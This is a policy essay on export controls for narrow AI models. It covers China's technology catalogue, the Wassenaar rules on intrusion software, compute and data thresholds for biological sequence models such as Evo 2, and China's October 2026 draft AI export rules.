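China already controls several narrow AI systems by function in its Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. The Catalogue is separate from China's control lists for nuclear, biological, chemical and missile items. Steptoe's *China updates its catalogue of technologies prohibited and restricted from export* explains that it covers technologies controlled for other reasons, such as national security, public interests and environmental protection. Companies cannot export prohibited technologies, and they need a licence to export restricted ones. The prohibited technologies include the production of Xuan paper, which calligraphers use, and the design of aircraft engines.

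Each technology on the list has "control points" that describe what the government controls. Deloitte's *Global Trade Advisory Alert* (2020) reports that the August 2020 revision added control points for AI interaction platforms, speech recognition and personalised recommendations. They belong to restricted item 086501X, on information processing. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025), a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the wording. One point covers "data analysis-based personalized information push service technology". This includes methods for learning a user's preferences, tracking them in real time and matching them with content, "based on continuous training and optimization with massive data". Other points cover "specialized" speech recognition and speech synthesis for Chinese and for ethnic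 minority languages.

The recommendation point would cover the system that chooses clips for a short-video app, whatever kind of neural network it uses. A developer could avoid the US control on geospatial software (0D521) by changing the network's design, but the recommendation point would still apply after such a change because the app would still recommend videos. An exporter also knows whether its product learns what users like. The control's limits are less clear because "massive data" has no numerical definition, so it is uncertain whether the control would cover a bookshop's system that does much the same thing on a smaller scale, suggesting titles from past purchases.

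Under the speech points, a general model that understands Mandarin and 50 other languages is arguably not "specialized" for Chinese, even if it outperforms every specialised product. A control based on function can therefore cover a narrow model and miss a general one with the same ability. The 2025 US compute threshold (4E091) did the reverse.

The 2020 revision came two weeks after President Trump ordered ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to sell the app's US business. CEP Magazine (2020) reports that analysts believed the recommendation point covered TikTok, and that Chinese officials would need at least 30 days to review an application. According to BestHub's *Will TikTok’s Core Algorithm Face Export Bans?*, the trade law professor Cui Fan advised companies with unfinished deals involving newly restricted technologies to pause negotiations and apply for licences.

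The text did not mention TikTok, but Beijing could use it to block the transfer of the app's most valuable technology in a sale that Washington was demanding. The transfer was still an issue in September 2025, when a Chinese official said that a framework agreement on TikTok's US business would include licensing the algorithm. China seems to have used the control partly for bargaining, so the fact that it kept the control is weak evidence that recommendation systems are dangerous to export.

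Later revisions did not change these points. Covington's *China revises catalogue of technologies prohibited or restricted from export* (2023) reports that the December 2023 revision cut the list from 164 items to 134. The July 2025 revision added technologies for making battery materials and extracting lithium, but changed nothing on AI.

In October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed a much larger change, with 23 new AI technologies. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists voiceprint recognition, which identifies people by voice, among the proposed restrictions. The public could comment until 15 November. The ministries had not published a final list by 28 October, according to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), an account based on the Chinese texts. Exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies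 since the draft appeared on 16 October.

A function entry for biology could borrow from the rules on risky laboratory research. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* cites a US policy that listed experiments of concern, such as any that "alters the host range or tropism of the agent or toxin". (Tropism is the range of cells or tissues that a virus infects.) An equivalent entry might cover models trained to predict which mutations would let a listed virus infect new hosts, while leaving out general structure predictors. But it would also cover health agencies' models, because the agencies want the same predictions to know which strains to watch.

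### When a function entry catches defenders

The same problem arose in cybersecurity. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement's members agreed to control tools connected with "intrusion software", amid concern about companies selling spyware to repressive governments. To meet the definition, software had to evade a computer's monitoring tools or defeat its protections. It also had to extract or change data, or alter a program's normal execution so that the program carried out instructions from outside.

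The members controlled the products used to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They did not control the intrusion software itself, so travelling with an infected laptop did not make someone an exporter.

But security researchers also write programs that fit the definition. When they find a flaw in a product, they often write a short program, called an exploit, to prove that an attacker could use the flaw. An explanation of how the exploit works can count as technology for developing intrusion software. Under the rule that BIS proposed in May 2015, a researcher in Texas could have needed a licence to send such an explanation to the product's manufacturer in Germany. The proposal required licences for every destination except Canada. Security companies objected that they would need huge numbers of licences for routine work.

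BIS did not adopt the proposal, and the United States renegotiated the text with the other Wassenaar members. In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". They also narrowed the wording from tools that operate intrusion software to tools for its "command and control". BIS put the revised controls into effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement, with a licence exception for many cybersecurity exports.

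The revised entry still covers software specially designed to generate intrusion software. A narrow model trained only to write working exploits might therefore already be covered, if it counts as software. A general coding model with the same ability probably would not be, because its developer did not design it for that purpose.

China's list has a broader entry, 206404X, which restricts "vulnerability discovery and mining technology" and has no written exemption for defenders. Chinese officials may grant licences for defensive work, but a company cannot tell from the text whether they will.

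Controls on biology models should include exemptions from the start. An entry on models that predict dangerous mutations could exempt transfers to public health agencies, or to companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA. The exemption would have to define those recipients carefully, since a weapons programme could describe itself as a vaccine institute.

### Compute adjusted for the kind of data

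President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report models to the government if training used more than 10²⁶ operations. It set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. The order did not require developers to get an export licence for these models. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025.

The lower threshold divides biological models into two groups:

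| Model | Training operations | Compared with 10²³ |
|---|---|---|
| RoseTTAFold, a protein structure predictor | At most 3.7 × 10²⁰ | At least 270 times below |
| Evo 2, smaller version | About 1.0 × 10²³ | Roughly equal |
| ESM3, largest version | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 11 times above |
| Evo 2, full version | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 22 times above |

*Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* puts RoseTTAFold three orders of magnitude below the threshold, but the paper's numbers give a gap of about 270 times, which is closer to two and a half orders of magnitude. Training the model took four weeks on eight chips and would have cost about $10,000 in 2023. The smaller Evo 2 has about 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 2.4 trillion tokens. The usual formula (six operations per parameter per token) puts it almost exactly at the threshold, so whether it falls above or below would depend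 on details of the count.

An exporter could do this calculation as easily as the one for 4E091, but "primarily" is harder to interpret. Suppose a developer trains a model of Evo 2's size on the same 9.3 trillion letters of DNA plus 10 trillion tokens of ordinary text. The total rises to about 4.6 × 10²⁴ operations, but the lower threshold arguably no longer applies, because DNA is only 48 percent of the data. The extra text would roughly double the computing bill, so adding it is an expensive way to avoid a control, but a company that wanted a model able to discuss biology in English might add it anyway.

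"Sequence data" is also a narrower category than biological data. A model trained mainly on microscope images of cells, or on measurements of how strongly proteins bind to each other, might fall outside the lower threshold no matter how much compute its training used.

Fine-tuning creates a larger gap. In experiments by Maiwald and colleagues, restoring a protein model's performance on viruses took at most 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, about 1/4,000 of the threshold. An entry could close this gap by counting the operations used to train the original model. Because Evo 2's original training alone exceeds the threshold, the entry would cover both the vaccine company's private version tuned on Nipah virus and a private version tuned on maize for plant breeders.

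*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) notes that the European Commission's guidelines use the same number, 10²³ operations, for a different purpose: as a sign that a model is general-purpose, provided it can generate language, images or video. That is a modest amount of training for a chatbot but a lot for a protein model. Adjusting the threshold for the kind of data corrects for this difference, but it still does not distinguish a dangerous protein model from a harmless one of the same size.

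### Training data

A control could instead depend on the model's training data. China's list already restricts exports of some data, including samples of handwritten Chinese characters and collections of Chinese text for character recognition. It also prohibits exports of China's geodetic, satellite, gravity and elevation databases.

The October 2026 draft extends this approach to models. Token Runner reports that the draft would prohibit exporting large models trained on China's "core data" and then offered as a service. Core data is a legal category for information that bears on national security and other vital state interests. Exporters would have to check their training data for any core data, regardless of what the model does or how small the share is.

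Some biosecurity researchers have proposed grading pathogen data by risk, much as laboratories have biosafety levels for work with dangerous microbes. Most data would stay open, with restrictions on only the most dangerous data, such as new measurements showing which mutations make a virus spread more easily. Biden's order had also called for a study of the security implications of biological datasets, especially those on pathogens.

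An export entry could cover any unpublished weights trained on data graded at the top level. It would not cover the general structure predictor or Evo 2. It might cover the vaccine company's model, depending on how officials had graded the company's measurements of Nipah virus. The company could check by comparing its records with the grades, which is simpler than deciding which of its weights are "required" to develop the virus.

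However, the check depends on good records, and a developer that downloads a large collection may not know everything in it. A second developer could also avoid the control by training a new model on the outputs of the first developer's model, without handling the restricted data. To prevent this, the entry would have to cover data generated by controlled models, as 4E091 did.

Officials would also have to decide how much restricted data a model must be trained on for the control to apply. A minimum share of the training data would be a poor test. Ten thousand measurements are a negligible part of a training set with trillions of letters, but they could still have a large effect if the developer fine-tuned the model on them.

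The main limit is that restrictions cannot recover data already public, including viral protein data that anyone can use to fine-tune an open model. Grading would therefore mostly protect new measurements, and only if other countries restricted theirs too. A detailed public list of the most dangerous kinds of data could also help a weapons programme decide what to collect.

### Measured capability

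Compute and data are indirect signs of what a model can do, but China's list also contains a direct test for one kind of narrow system. Another point in item 086501X restricts technology for translating Chinese into foreign languages if it scores above 4.5 out of 5 on a machine translation assessment. CSET's translator thinks the assessment probably refers to a 2019 standard from the China Electronics Standardization Association, which grades systems from 0 to 5.

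The exporter can run the test itself. The control applies to any method of translation, so it doesn't become obsolete when developers change network designs. But it may lose its purpose once foreign systems also score above 4.5, because a fixed score then protects very little.

The October 2026 draft includes a relative test. It would restrict large models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, models with at least two trillion parameters, and models that rank in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export. A model controlled only because of its ranking would drop out of the control once it fell out of the top ten. But a company negotiating a sale in March might not know whether its model would still need a licence in June. The ranking test also suits general models better than narrow ones, because few public rankings cover narrow tasks such as detecting trucks.

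Narrow models have the advantage of being easier to test. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that tests of task-specific systems can measure the intended task, cover the expected inputs, and give the same result when someone else repeats them. General-purpose models lack a single task to test, so regulators use compute and size instead, which are easy to measure but often "poor proxies" for harm.

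The satellite detector fits this description well. Suppose officials keep a set of images containing 1,000 trucks. The detector marks 1,000 objects, of which 900 are trucks and 100 are not. Two standard measures are:

recall = trucks found ÷ all trucks = 900 ÷ 1,000 = 90%

precision = trucks found ÷ all objects marked = 900 ÷ 1,000 = 90%

An entry might cover detectors that score at least 85 percent on both recall and precision. A developer could avoid it by raising the cut-off, the confidence score above which the detector marks an object. The detector would then mark fewer objects. It might find only 800 of 1,000 trucks, with 20 false alarms, for a recall of 80 percent and a precision of 98 percent. The exported model would pass as uncontrolled, and the buyer could lower the cut-off again in seconds. A better test would measure performance across all possible cut-offs, as researchers usually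 do.

A control based on test scores would give developers a reason to want low scores. They could export a model before training was complete and let the customer finish training it. Officials could allow for this by fine-tuning the model before testing it, but they would have to decide how much effort to put in. Scores also depend on the test images, since a detector that works well over desert may fail over forest.

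Biological models are much harder to test. Users adapt genome models such as Evo 2 to many tasks, as they do general-purpose models. Wang and colleagues still count a general-purpose model as general-purpose after someone fine-tunes it for one task. Scores on biological tasks do not convert into a risk of harm, so officials would have no obvious place to set the limit.

An entry based on measured capability would need an exception for testing. Sharing test results with foreign experts may itself require a licence, so without an exception, companies might have to get a licence before they could determine whether their model requires one.

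### Inputs: the 2025 control on laboratory instruments

For biological AI, BIS chose to control laboratory equipment rather than models. In January 2025, it created ECCN 3A069 for certain flow cytometers and mass spectrometers, and a matching entry for related technology. A flow cytometer passes cells one at a time through laser beams and measures the light they scatter or emit. The most advanced can record dozens of properties of each cell. A mass spectrometer separates molecules by the ratio of their mass to their electric charge, which lets scientists identify the proteins in a sample.

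BIS reasoned that these instruments produce large amounts of detailed, high-quality biological data, which is useful for developing AI models and biological design tools. It was concerned about military uses of biotechnology, including biological weapons and enhancing human performance.

This kind of control is the easiest for an exporter to check, because whether it applies depends on the instrument's specifications. It is also harder to avoid than a control on files, because a mass spectrometer can't be posted online and every unit has to be delivered.

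The link between the controlled instruments and AI is less direct than BIS's reasoning suggests. Evo 2 learned from DNA sequences, and 3A069 does not cover the sequencing machines that produce them. Protein models such as ESM3 also learn largely from sequences that anyone can download. The controlled instruments matter more for models of how cells behave or which proteins they make. Even for these models, a foreign developer can use instruments it already owns, send samples to a laboratory abroad, or buy from a non-US manufacturer whose products are outside the EAR. Non-public datasets are usually EAR99.

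The control also affects many customers who have nothing to do with AI. Hospitals and drug companies use flow cytometers to study immune cells and blood cancers, so a licence requirement meant to slow down model developers can delay ordinary medical research.

BIS issued 3A069, which controls instruments, in a separate rule from its 2025 framework on AI chips and model weights, so the framework's repeal did not affect it. 3A069 is the only US control that BIS justified by reference to biological AI models, though it does not cover any model.

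### Would a new entry achieve anything?

Whichever property an entry used, it would face the objections that developers publish most specialised models and that foreign developers can build their own. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* explains why both objections are especially serious in biology. Many of the developers are university groups and small companies spread around the world, so officials would have trouble tracking them, and a control in one country would have little effect on work in another. Many also have little money for compliance, so a badly written entry could discourage useful research.

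Gomes argues more broadly against restricting open weights, because copies spread too easily for one country to contain them, and people who lose access turn to foreign suppliers or unofficial channels, where nobody monitors what they do. Gomes's evidence includes the smuggling of at least $160 million worth of restricted AI chips and the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a powerful open model in January 2025 despite US chip controls. This evidence is mostly about chips and chatbots, so it is of little use for predicting how the market for protein models would respond. But protein models are cheaper to train and easier to copy, so there is little reason to expect a control on them to work better.

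Gomes instead proposes putting safeguards into the hardware, for example chips that keep verifiable records of training runs and limit large unapproved ones. This seems a poor fit for narrow models, because someone who can train a structure predictor on eight older chips does not need the hardware that such a system would monitor.

China's draft would leave technology that is already public outside the controls, as the United States does. According to Token Runner, though, it would not exempt new open-source releases, which the ministry lists among the cases that could receive automatic licences. One developer, MiniMax, told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October that it had registered the open-source release of some of its models. Chinese officials would therefore learn of a release beforehand and might be able to stop it. BIS could do something similar by excepting certain weights from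 its publication rule, as it did for encryption software and firearm files. Model developers would probably challenge the exception on free speech grounds, and university groups would have to ask permission for releases they now make routinely.

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, says the draft controls would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not access through APIs, websites or apps. This would let Chinese companies keep selling to foreign customers while the weights stay in China. The Commerce Department took the opposite position in its letter to Anthropic. The draft would not stop a foreign user from querying a dangerous protein model on a Chinese server.

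There is still a case for a new entry. Some companies keep their best biological models private, as EvolutionaryScale did with the largest version of ESM3, and a control on unpublished weights would at least cover those. A written entry would also be more predictable than a letter, because companies could check their models against it in advance and comment on the wording. The United States could also propose the entry to the Australia Group, as it did successfully with the synthesizer software. Adoption there would extend the control to developers in other member countries, but not to those in China.

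Foreign competition is a weaker objection to a control when the model depends on data that nobody else has. A foreign laboratory can train another truck detector or fine-tune Evo 2 on public sequences, but it cannot easily reproduce a model trained on years of unpublished experiments with a dangerous virus. An entry limited to closed weights trained on such data would cover very few models and spare most university groups. Its value would depend on the owners keeping the data and weights secret, and on officials being able to define dangerous experiments without also catching vaccine developers' work.
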